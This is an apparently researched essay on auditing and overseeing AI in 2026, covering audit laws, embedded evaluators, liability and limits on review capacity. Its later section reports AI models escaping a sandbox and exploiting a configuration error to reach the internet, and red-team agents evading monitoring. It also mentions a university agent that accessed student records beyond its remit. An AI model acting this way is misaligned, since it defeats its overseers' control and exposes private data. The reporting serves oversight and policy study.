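### Annual audits in Illinois

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), companies that train the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California's and New York's laws on such companies don't require this.

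The auditor and the company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must be allowed to see everything it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents that the company has published with redactions, but the company may forbid it to copy material or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

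The audit covers the company's plans for catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack by an AI model that causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model that made 400 wrong benefit decisions a day would not be covered. The company also writes its own safety framework and chooses the thresholds. An auditor can find that a company broke its own rules, but a company with lax rules could pass.

If the auditor finds a violation, only the state's attorney general can act on it. According to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford these fines, so it may worry more about publication.

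### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised that evaluators there would have "employee-like access".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

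On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

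This is a large improvement on METR's earlier position. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of Anthropic's February report with five passages that the public couldn't see. An evaluator who works from such material depends on what the company chose to write down. METR's reviews of the August report also didn't come out until 20 October and 5 November.

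Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank regulators appoint their own examiners and can order a bank to change its practices, whereas Anthropic picked METR itself, and METR can only publish what it finds.

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Apollo's team of six will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that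 prevent OpenAI from demanding a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

The terms are much stricter about conversations with staff. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its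 relationships with evaluators.

These restrictions could hide the kind of failure that preceded the Hugging Face attack, when one OpenAI team never learned what another had seen. An evaluator who speaks only to approved employees and can't read their messages might not learn it either.

Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

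### The White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, use an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the reports. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

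The companies design the controls, so an auditor could confirm that the controls work as intended even if they were never adequate. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company or what independence requires. She has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but she is right that two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

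OpenAI said its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds that plausible but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. The accord's commitments are so loose that a company can comply while doing much less than it promised elsewhere.

### What an auditor can learn from the logs

An auditor who arrives after a decision depends heavily on records. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can meet this kind of duty without showing whether a person could have intervened.

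On his account, an auditor can use a record to establish such a fact only if it describes events in legally relevant categories, for example by marking a file as protected medical data. The record must also contain the relation on which the answer depends. If the question is whether medical data leaked into a letter to an employer, the record must show whether anything in the letter came from the medical file. If it shows only that the file was opened and the letter was sent, the auditor may suspect a leak but can't tell whether one occurred.

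Suppose the benefits office's log records that the software prepared a refusal at 10:02:00, a caseworker approved it 13 seconds later and the letter went out a second after that. Even if nobody has tampered with the log, the auditor can't tell whether the caseworker had the authority to reverse the refusal, or whether the letter would have gone out while she was still reading the file. The log would also have to record her permissions at that moment and when the letter would go out if she did nothing. If it showed that every letter went out 14 seconds after the software prepared the refusal, whatever the caseworker did, the auditor could conclude that effective oversight was impossible.

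Janssen's central point is almost true by definition, since nobody can recover a fact from a log that doesn't contain it, but it still helps an office decide what to record. He doesn't claim that better records guarantee good oversight, because records can be false and overseers can be incompetent. He also excludes questions, such as fairness, that don't depend on particular events. He plans to give three expert panels different kinds of log and compare how many questions they answer correctly, but he has no results yet.

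Besides reading logs, auditors can interview the caseworkers, or ask one to stop a letter and see what happens. But they need to know where to look. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), a professional auditor of AI systems, describes auditing a university whose AI agent was supposed to answer general questions but had started to open students' personal records. The engineers had seen this in the access logs and fixed it without recording the incident. August finds that most organisations keep no record of such near misses. She wants independent audits to cover testing as well as released products.

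### Who pays the auditor?

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. California and Illinois forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but a lenient auditor may still expect the company to hire it again.

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's hard to say which mattered most.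 Remeasuring smoke is also easier than rechecking a judgment about an AI company's safeguards.

A regulator could use the same design for AI by collecting fees from all developers and assigning the auditors itself. None of the 2026 arrangements does this. METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment, though its *Featured Research* discloses that companies give it access and free use of their models. It still needs the companies' goodwill, because a company that dislikes its findings could decline to invite it back.

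Doing other business with the company it audits can also compromise an auditor. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Similarly, in financial auditing, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more in 2000 from other services to the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and it approved accounts that proved badly misleading. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect their work.

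### Too few experts and too few visits

Only a few small organisations, mostly nonprofits, can evaluate the most advanced models. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a company like Anthropic, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Stricter independence rules could worsen the shortage, since many of the people who understand these systems recently worked for the companies that build them. Desai suggests combining technical evaluators with professional auditors, who know how to assess controls and evidence, which would help but wouldn't increase the number of people who understand the models.

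Outside checks are too infrequent to replace the office's own daily sample. Suppose an update to the benefits software adds 200 wrong refusals a day just after the annual audit. If the office works 250 days a year and nobody else notices, the update will cause about 50,000 wrong refusals before the next audit. Quarterly retesting would still allow about 12,500.

Frequent visits don't help much if the auditor looks at the wrong things. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or the implants, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. French authorities found in 2010 that PIP had used industrial silicone. EU law now requires unannounced audits of such manufacturers at least once every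 five years. An auditor of the benefits office could similarly add claims with known mistakes to the queue without warning and check real decisions against the claimants' files.

Auditors who can't read all the evidence may have AI read it, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. The auditors have to test their AI tools, as the benefits office has to test its automated reviewer, and they should avoid relying on a model from the company under investigation. The Illinois law requires auditors to describe their methods in the report, so readers should at least be able to ask how much of the evidence a person read.

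## Who answers for a mistake that no human reviewed?

Every method of finding errors, however good, misses some. A claimant whose case it misses needs someone to explain the decision, hear her side and remedy the mistake.

Suppose a fruit picker loses her flat because the benefits software wrongly refused her claim. The supplier had released an update that misreads seasonal workers' contracts, and the office had installed it. The manager who set the software's limits hadn't thought to count refusals to seasonal workers separately. The caseworker whose name is on every refusal letter sees only a list of the day's letters.

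Software can't answer for its own mistakes. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) write in *Better together* that the law holds people liable in order to compensate the victim and to deter others from doing the same. An AI system has no legal personality and owns nothing, so it can't compensate anyone, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter it. A person or an organisation has to be responsible instead, and the caseworker is the easiest person to find.

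### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame for something they had little control over, while the people who designed and managed the system escape attention. Elish compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology.

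One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island. The operators who cut back the emergency cooling had no direct display of the water level in part of the system, and had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the blockages that set off the accident. But within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

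Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety practices but also found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she may have deserved some of the blame even if she took too much of it.

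These few famous accidents show how operators come to take the blame unfairly, but not how often it happens. The same conditions exist in the benefits office. Elish describes operators' tendency to become "liability sponges", who take on responsibility that nobody else has accepted. Fink raises much the same concern about officials who are accountable for decisions they can't influence. In Leiden University's summary, she adds that a human shouldn't be the only thing standing between a great decision and a disaster.

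The caseworker may be a contractor. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, writes that some companies dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI and then hired them back as contractors to supervise it, though she doesn't say how common this is. A contractor would be especially convenient to blame, because the office could end her contract after a scandal and leave the software unchanged.

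### Who could have prevented it?

The table compares the people and organisations that could answer to the fruit picker.

| Who | What they could have done about the update | Could they compensate her? | What they could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caseworker named on the letter | Almost nothing | No | Little, unless she gets time to read the file |
| A named senior manager | Delay the update, demand tests, stop the letters | Rarely | Why the office trusted the software |
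| The office (the deployer) | The same, and pay for more staff | Yes | Why it refused this claim |
| The supplier (the provider) | Test the update on seasonal contracts | Yes, if the law or a contract requires it | How the software reads contracts |
| Whoever set the limits | Count seasonal workers separately | Rarely | Why the limits overlooked them |

The office is the obvious place for the fruit picker to start, because it made the decision and has her file and the money. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation from the deployer. But a penalty may do little to deter a public office, since taxpayers would pay it and the people who made the choices might not notice.

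The supplier had the best chance to catch the fault, but she would find it harder to claim against the supplier than against the office. A new EU product liability directive, which covers software, applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a wrongly refused benefit wouldn't qualify by itself. She would probably have to claim from the office, which could then try to recover the money from the supplier under their contract.

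### Named managers

Financial regulators make it harder to lose track of who in an organisation is responsible. A commentary in the National Law Review points out that US brokers must name the people who supervise their staff and automated systems. If a trading algorithm malfunctions, the firm can't escape liability by blaming the software.

The commentary proposes the same for highly autonomous AI. A senior person would answer for the system's conduct and have the authority to pause it and enough knowledge to judge when to do so. Written procedures would set out how the firm monitors the system, when activity goes to human reviewers and who those reviewers are. The commentary claims that this approach has helped markets absorb new technology for decades, but offers no evidence.

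British banks, for example, have had to tell regulators since 2016 what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators can penalise a manager personally if the bank breaks the rules in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the platform.

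Abarca's job was to find out whether the bank could rely on the supplier, even though he didn't write the software. The benefits manager didn't write the faulty update either. A manager who knows she may be asked whether she checked that she could rely on her supplier has a good reason to ask for tests before she installs an update.

The "reasonable steps" test also protects managers who did their job well. If the benefits manager had tested the update thoroughly and the fault still got through, no individual would be liable. If she has the title but no budget and no power to stop the software, naming her only moves the blame to someone more senior who also has little control over it.

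The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tries to avoid this by dividing the work and requiring resources for it. The code is for companies that develop models such as those behind chatbots, and they may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes its four responsibilities for systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale. Applied to the benefits office, they might look like this:

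- **Risk oversight:** the office's board checks that managers are handling the risks.
- **Risk ownership:** the head of benefits manages the risks and deals with serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** a risk officer helps her and watches how well she does it.
- **Assurance:** an internal auditor tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

Those responsible must also receive appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. A caseworker with 12.6 seconds per claim doesn't have a useful amount of any of these.

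Dividing the work this way stops the head of benefits from assessing her own work, but after a failure, each of the four can blame the other three. The code also allocates duties only within a company and gives people like the fruit picker no claim against anyone. An office that borrowed the scheme would still have to decide who speaks to the fruit picker. The risk owner seems the right choice because that person could have stopped the letters.

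### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues argue that someone must answer to the fruit picker even if everyone in the office took sensible precautions and nobody could have foreseen the fault. They call this "strict moral answerability", by analogy with offences for which a person can be liable even if they meant no harm and weren't careless. Someone who is answerable owes an explanation to the people entitled to demand one, but isn't necessarily to blame.

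The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that the manager had such an opportunity earlier. She couldn't have stopped this particular letter, because she didn't know it was wrong, but she could guard against wrong refusals in general, for example by testing updates or counting refusals by group. The reason for taking those precautions is the harm a wrong refusal does, so by taking them she was already responding to that reason. Her role required her to guard against this kind of harm, and that is enough to make her answerable when it happens.

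She can then justify what she did by showing that her precautions were adequate, or excuse it by admitting a gap and showing that she couldn't reasonably have known about it. She can also show that the harm lay outside her role or that the software didn't cause it, or she can apologise. Blame is appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

On this account, whoever set the limits is mainly answerable. The caseworker isn't, because she never had the power to take precautions. If the limits were sound and the software failed to follow them, the supplier is answerable. The manager and the supplier can also both be fully answerable for the same harm, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them, so neither can escape it by blaming the other.

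One objection concerns moral luck, the idea that we judge people partly on things they can't control. Suppose two offices install the same faulty update with the same precautions, but only one serves a farming area. Its manager has to face an evicted claimant, while the other manager never hears about the fault.

Baum and colleagues accept that luck plays a part, and say that anyone who takes on a role accepts some of it. They also say that bad luck alone doesn't put a manager at fault, since she isn't to blame if she has a good justification. This is convincing as long as people keep explanation and blame apart, but they often don't. A manager who has to explain herself on television has suffered something close to punishment, however good her answer is. Even so, she accepted the job's risks along with its salary, while the fruit picker agreed to nothing. If bad luck must leave one of them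 worse off, it seems fairer that the manager should at least have to explain herself.

Like the rest of Baum and colleagues' account, the theory covers only a single person who directs AI agents, and it doesn't settle who pays. They insist that the fruit picker is owed an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the software did, but that answer may disappoint her. The manager could explain the precautions she took without knowing why the software refused this claim.

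### A model of penalties

Penalties in contracts could give a supplier a stronger reason to keep its oversight genuine. These penalties are sums that one business promises to pay another, not fines from a regulator. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) uses a mathematical model to study when courts would enforce penalties large enough to have this effect. The model is not evidence of how courts or companies behave.

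Suppose the benefits office pays its supplier extra to keep skilled people ready to catch the software's mistakes. The office can't tell whether these people are able to catch them, and their skills may fade if the software is usually right. The supplier could show its good faith by promising to pay a large sum for each mistake that the office can prove got through. A supplier without capable reviewers would find that promise too expensive.

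For the promise to work, the sum must be large enough to make up for the failures that the office can't prove. As a multiple of the actual loss, it must be at least

1 / (θ(1 − s))

Here θ is the chance of proving a failure if the AI that checks the work shares none of the mistakes of the AI that did it, and s is the fraction by which shared mistakes reduce that chance. If θ is 0.85 and s is 0.4, the office can prove 51% of failures. The supplier must then promise to pay 1.96 times the loss, or about €19,600 for a loss of €10,000. It also needs enough capital or insurance to cover that amount, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise.

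English courts won't enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that they would count real human oversight as such an interest, but only in cases where the promise is large enough to work. Whether it is large enough depends on what businesses expect courts to enforce, so the expectations feed on themselves:

next expected multiple = 1 + u × F(m)

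In this formula, m is the multiple that businesses currently expect courts to enforce, F(m) is the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough, and u is how far above the actual loss courts will go when they recognise the interest. Bauer sets u at 3 for England, after a case in which the courts accepted a default interest rate four times the standard rate.

With these figures, expectations that start above 1.77 rise to 4, and those that start lower fall to 1. When expectations are at 1, a supplier promises only to cover the actual loss. That promise proves nothing about its reviewers, so clients have no reason to pay extra for them. For the United States, Bauer sets u at 0, and expectations always end at 1. In England, if insurance were withdrawn for long enough, expectations could fall below 1.77, and they would stay low even after the insurance came back.

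Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, says that no court is known to have recognised this interest and that the figures are calibrated rather than estimated. A computer has checked part of the proof, but that check can't show whether the assumptions are true. The weakest assumption is that courts would protect oversight only where the promise already works. A judge could conclude from Article 14 of the AI Act that the office has a legitimate interest in effective oversight, and expectations would then no longer be self-reinforcing. Businesses might also avoid the problem by writing the penalty as a price adjustment, which English penalty law doesn't cover. Either way, the supplier would pay the office, and the fruit picker would get nothing unless the office passed the money on.

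### Is there a right to a human decision?

A claimant could have all of this, including an explanation and compensation, and still object that a machine should never have decided her case. This objection applies even to correct decisions.

One version appeals to dignity. A refusal is an exercise of power over someone's life, and the office should treat her as a person whose reasons count. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a struggling student and learns that he has to look after his siblings. The teacher can then adjust his deadlines, where a fixed standard would penalise him. This is partly about accuracy, because software could also ask about siblings. But software can't understand from its own life what such a burden is like. Human officials may not understand it either, and they may show more sympathy to people who resemble them.

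In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people in a democracy should be judged by someone who could one day stand in their place. A juror could find herself on trial, so she judges as an equal who has to live under the same rules. A machine can't go to prison, so it can't judge as an equal in this sense, however accurate or sympathetic it is. They suggest that robot judges would be acceptable once there are robot defendants.

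Their main example is the criminal jury, and the argument is weaker for a benefits office. A caseworker could lose her job and need benefits herself, so the roles can be reversed, but she has usually been hired to apply rules, not to represent the public. If human caseworkers made more mistakes than the software, having everyone judged by an equal would also mean that more people lost their homes, and some claimants would surely prefer the machine.

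In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that there is a general right of this kind. He considers several possible grounds for it, including accuracy, the chance to take part and the giving of reasons, and finds that none justifies it. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. His doubts are reasonable, because even before the benefits office bought the software, a caseworker could have refused a claim on paper without speaking to anyone, and the reasons in her letter might not have been her real ones.

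But calibration describes how a system performs over many cases. Even if the office showed the fruit picker that 99% of its decisions are right, hers could be among the 1% that are wrong. Huq's argument is strong against giving everyone a human decision from the start, but weaker against letting someone who faces eviction put her case to a person who can change the outcome.

### Would an appeal be enough?

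If the purpose is to give the claimant a hearing, an appeal on request can do that. Someone free to change the decision must actually review it. The claimant must also know she can appeal, find it easy to do so, and get a ruling before she loses her flat.

An appeal may satisfy Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument for judgment by equals, depending on whose right that judgment is. If the right belongs to the claimant, she can give it up by not appealing, as long as she really had the choice. But if judgment by equals is part of how a democracy should govern, she can't waive it for everyone else, and the decisions that nobody appeals remain a problem.

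Appeals also have to remain possible when many people make them. If one refused claimant in twenty appeals, the office receives 400 appeals a day, and listening to someone takes longer than checking a file. If each appeal takes 30 minutes, all twenty reviewers could hear 280 a day and would have no time for other checks. The backlog would grow by 120 a day, so after a year of 250 working days, 30,000 people would be waiting, and a new appellant would wait about 107 working days. If half of those refused appealed, perhaps because AI tools made it easy to write an appeal, the office would need 286 reviewers to hear them all.

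Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, had a similar problem. Hospitals and others who dispute a payment decision can appeal to an administrative judge, who is supposed to rule within 90 days. These appeals rose from about 60,000 in the 2011 fiscal year to more than 384,000 in 2013, and many appellants waited for years. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that a court couldn't order the government to clear the backlog by fixed dates without first finding that this was possible. Congress then provided money for more administrative judges, and in 2018 a court ordered the government to clear the backlog by the end of the 2022 fiscal year.

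The benefits office could also reduce the number of appeals, because it controls how many claims its software refuses. If the software refused 5,600 claims a day instead of 8,000, and people appealed at the same rate, the office's twenty reviewers could keep up. The office would have to either leave the doubtful claims for a caseworker, which would take up time needed for appeals, or pay them, which would mean paying some people who don't qualify.

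The office could also pay claimants while they wait for a hearing, if the law allows. This would keep claimants from losing their homes during a long wait. Delays would also cost the office money, giving it a reason to hire more reviewers. But the payments would encourage people with hopeless cases to appeal, so the queue might grow before it shrank.

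## Should a system run if nobody can check it?

All the substitutes described so far let the system keep running. Some critics argue that nothing should replace the human, and that if people can't check a system, its operator should slow it down, narrow its tasks or switch it off until they can.

Hiroki Naito, a researcher at a Japanese instruments company, argues for a strong version of this position in *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Naito wants strict limits on the number of cases people handle in a day, a ban on approving cases in batches, approval screens that deliberately slow reviewers down, and limits on how fast organisations adopt AI. Naito concludes that as AI becomes more capable, its autonomous use in high-stakes work will shrink. This is doubtful as a prediction, because the software company whose reviewers fell behind let more changes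 through without them, but it makes more sense as a recommendation.

### Keeping the inflow within review capacity

A later paper by Naito (2026), *Flow-by-Flow*, turns the idea into a design. Let V be the number of items that need review in a given period, L the time a proper review of one item takes, and C the total time the reviewers have. Real review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

In the benefits office, 20 reviewers would permit 1,400 decisions a day, not 40,000.

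When an institution takes in more than its reviewers can properly check, they skip items or rush them. Naito cites a study of patent examiners who got less time per application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Hiring helps only for a while if the load V × L keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year. Suppose an institution starts with s times the capacity it needs, its load grows at a yearly rate g and its staff stays the same. It runs out of capacity after

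t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

years. With twice the capacity it needs and 30% growth, that takes 2.6 years. Doubling the staff buys another 2.6 years, and so does each further doubling. Permanently removing 95% of the load would buy 11.4 years. If the institution hires a fixed number of people every year, it lasts longer but still runs out eventually. Only slowing the growth of the load to the rate at which capacity grows prevents this.

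*Flow-by-Flow* is meant for institutions to which anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and journals. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The design has three parts:

- The institution caps the hours its reviewers spend each week, and unfinished work waits.
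- A score estimates how much work each submission will take, using only things a computer can count, such as claims, pages and references. An application with twice the median number of claims and three times the median length scores 6 if both count equally.
- A submission that scores too high, or exceeds the submitter's allowance, carries an extra cost. A verified person must pay it in time, not money, and separately for each submission.

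No person or AI judges a submission's content before it is admitted, because an AI could be wrong and a person would use up the time that the cap protects. To show that such a burden is possible, Naito imagines making submitters wait in an office that checks their identity. A submission eight times over the threshold might require a 16-hour wait. Naito doesn't recommend this version, which would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away.

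Nobody has tried the design. Naito ran a simulation with 100,000 sets of assumed values for unknowns such as growth rates, and the design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. If submitters learned to get around the score within about six years, the design beat stronger supervision in fewer than half of the sets. In the typical set, more than 90% of demand exceeded capacity by year 20, whatever the institution did. Naito acknowledges that these results follow from the assumptions and aren't evidence that the design works.

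The most robust part is a limit on submissions per person, which the preprint server arXiv set at two a month in 2026. A similar limit wouldn't help the benefits office, where most claimants apply once. The office could cap the number of decisions its software makes, but just as many people would still need money, so some claimants would get a careful review and the rest would wait in a queue.

### Making the institution justify the system first

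Limiting the flow assumes that people check well when they have time. Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts this. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, draft laws and official guidance. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a decision, so his criticism applies less to people who monitor a system over time.

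Most of the research he reviews suggests that people can't do this job reliably. They defer to wrong recommendations, and when they override the software, they often make the result worse. He also argues that an oversight requirement can do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk, when sentencing. The court knew about concerns over errors and bias, so it required a written list of them and relied on the judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

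Even perfect checking wouldn't answer every objection. Someone who thinks the police shouldn't use facial recognition at all has no reason to welcome a more accurate version, and good oversight would make the system harder to oppose.

Green doesn't want governments to abandon algorithms or to let them run alone. He proposes "institutional oversight", which starts with a written report from the agency that wants the system. The report must show that the use doesn't cross a red line, such as a violation of fundamental rights. It must also consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far tests support trusting the algorithm, which together suggest who should decide:

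| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit |

Where people and software will work together, the agency would also have to show by experiment that people can oversee the software. Researchers would test laypeople first and then the staff who will use it. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

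Green's proposal would move the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use a system. Under many of the policies Green surveyed, an agency can adopt a system if it assigns a person to oversee it. Anyone who objects then has to show that the oversight doesn't work, usually after the harm has happened and with records that the agency holds. Green would assume that oversight doesn't work until the agency proves otherwise, so the agency couldn't use the system if nobody had tested the oversight or the results were unclear.

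The proposal has weaknesses. The agency writes its own report, and a council may approve a system it doesn't understand. Keeping the old way of working also requires no proof, so an inconclusive test leaves it in place even if caseworkers make more mistakes than the software. Green's table partly fixes this, because it lets a well-tested algorithm make routine decisions largely alone.

### The pauses of 2026

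In 2026 some AI developers stopped parts of their work because their safeguards fell short. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Within nine hours of Amodei's September essay, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

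Later in September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, the Associated Press reported, said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

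OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a modest standard, and OpenAI set it, ran the test and judged the result. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the new offline environments, is dated 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, but hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs.

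On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay (UA.News, 2026, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*). Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before it began, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. This is close to Green's order of proof, except that Anthropic itself decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Smaller research projects continued during the delay. Earlier in November, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

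The pauses show that a developer can stop for days or weeks and will sometimes choose to. They are much weaker evidence of how a legal rule would work, because the companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart. OpenAI's published test checked whether agents could escape unseen, so passing it didn't mean that people could check the agents' work. The companies also interrupted training, which few outsiders depend on from day to day, whereas a benefits office that switches off its software stops paying people.

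Amodei says only a law would make every company comply. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the article, describes the rule he prefers. The authorities would set levels of capability, and developers could not train or deploy models above a given level without matching safeguards. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.

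Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded with their own scheme of capability levels. A company would have to prove its safeguards before moving up a level, and the first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. This would make human checking a condition for going further, but Altman and Brockman didn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

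### What withholding costs

If the benefits office decided only as many claims as its staff could check, the backlog would grow by 38,600 claimants a day. The software's 400 daily mistakes are serious, but a claimant still waiting for a decision can't pay her rent either. Naito accepts that urgent cases need a faster route and that the law protects people's right to a decision within a reasonable time.

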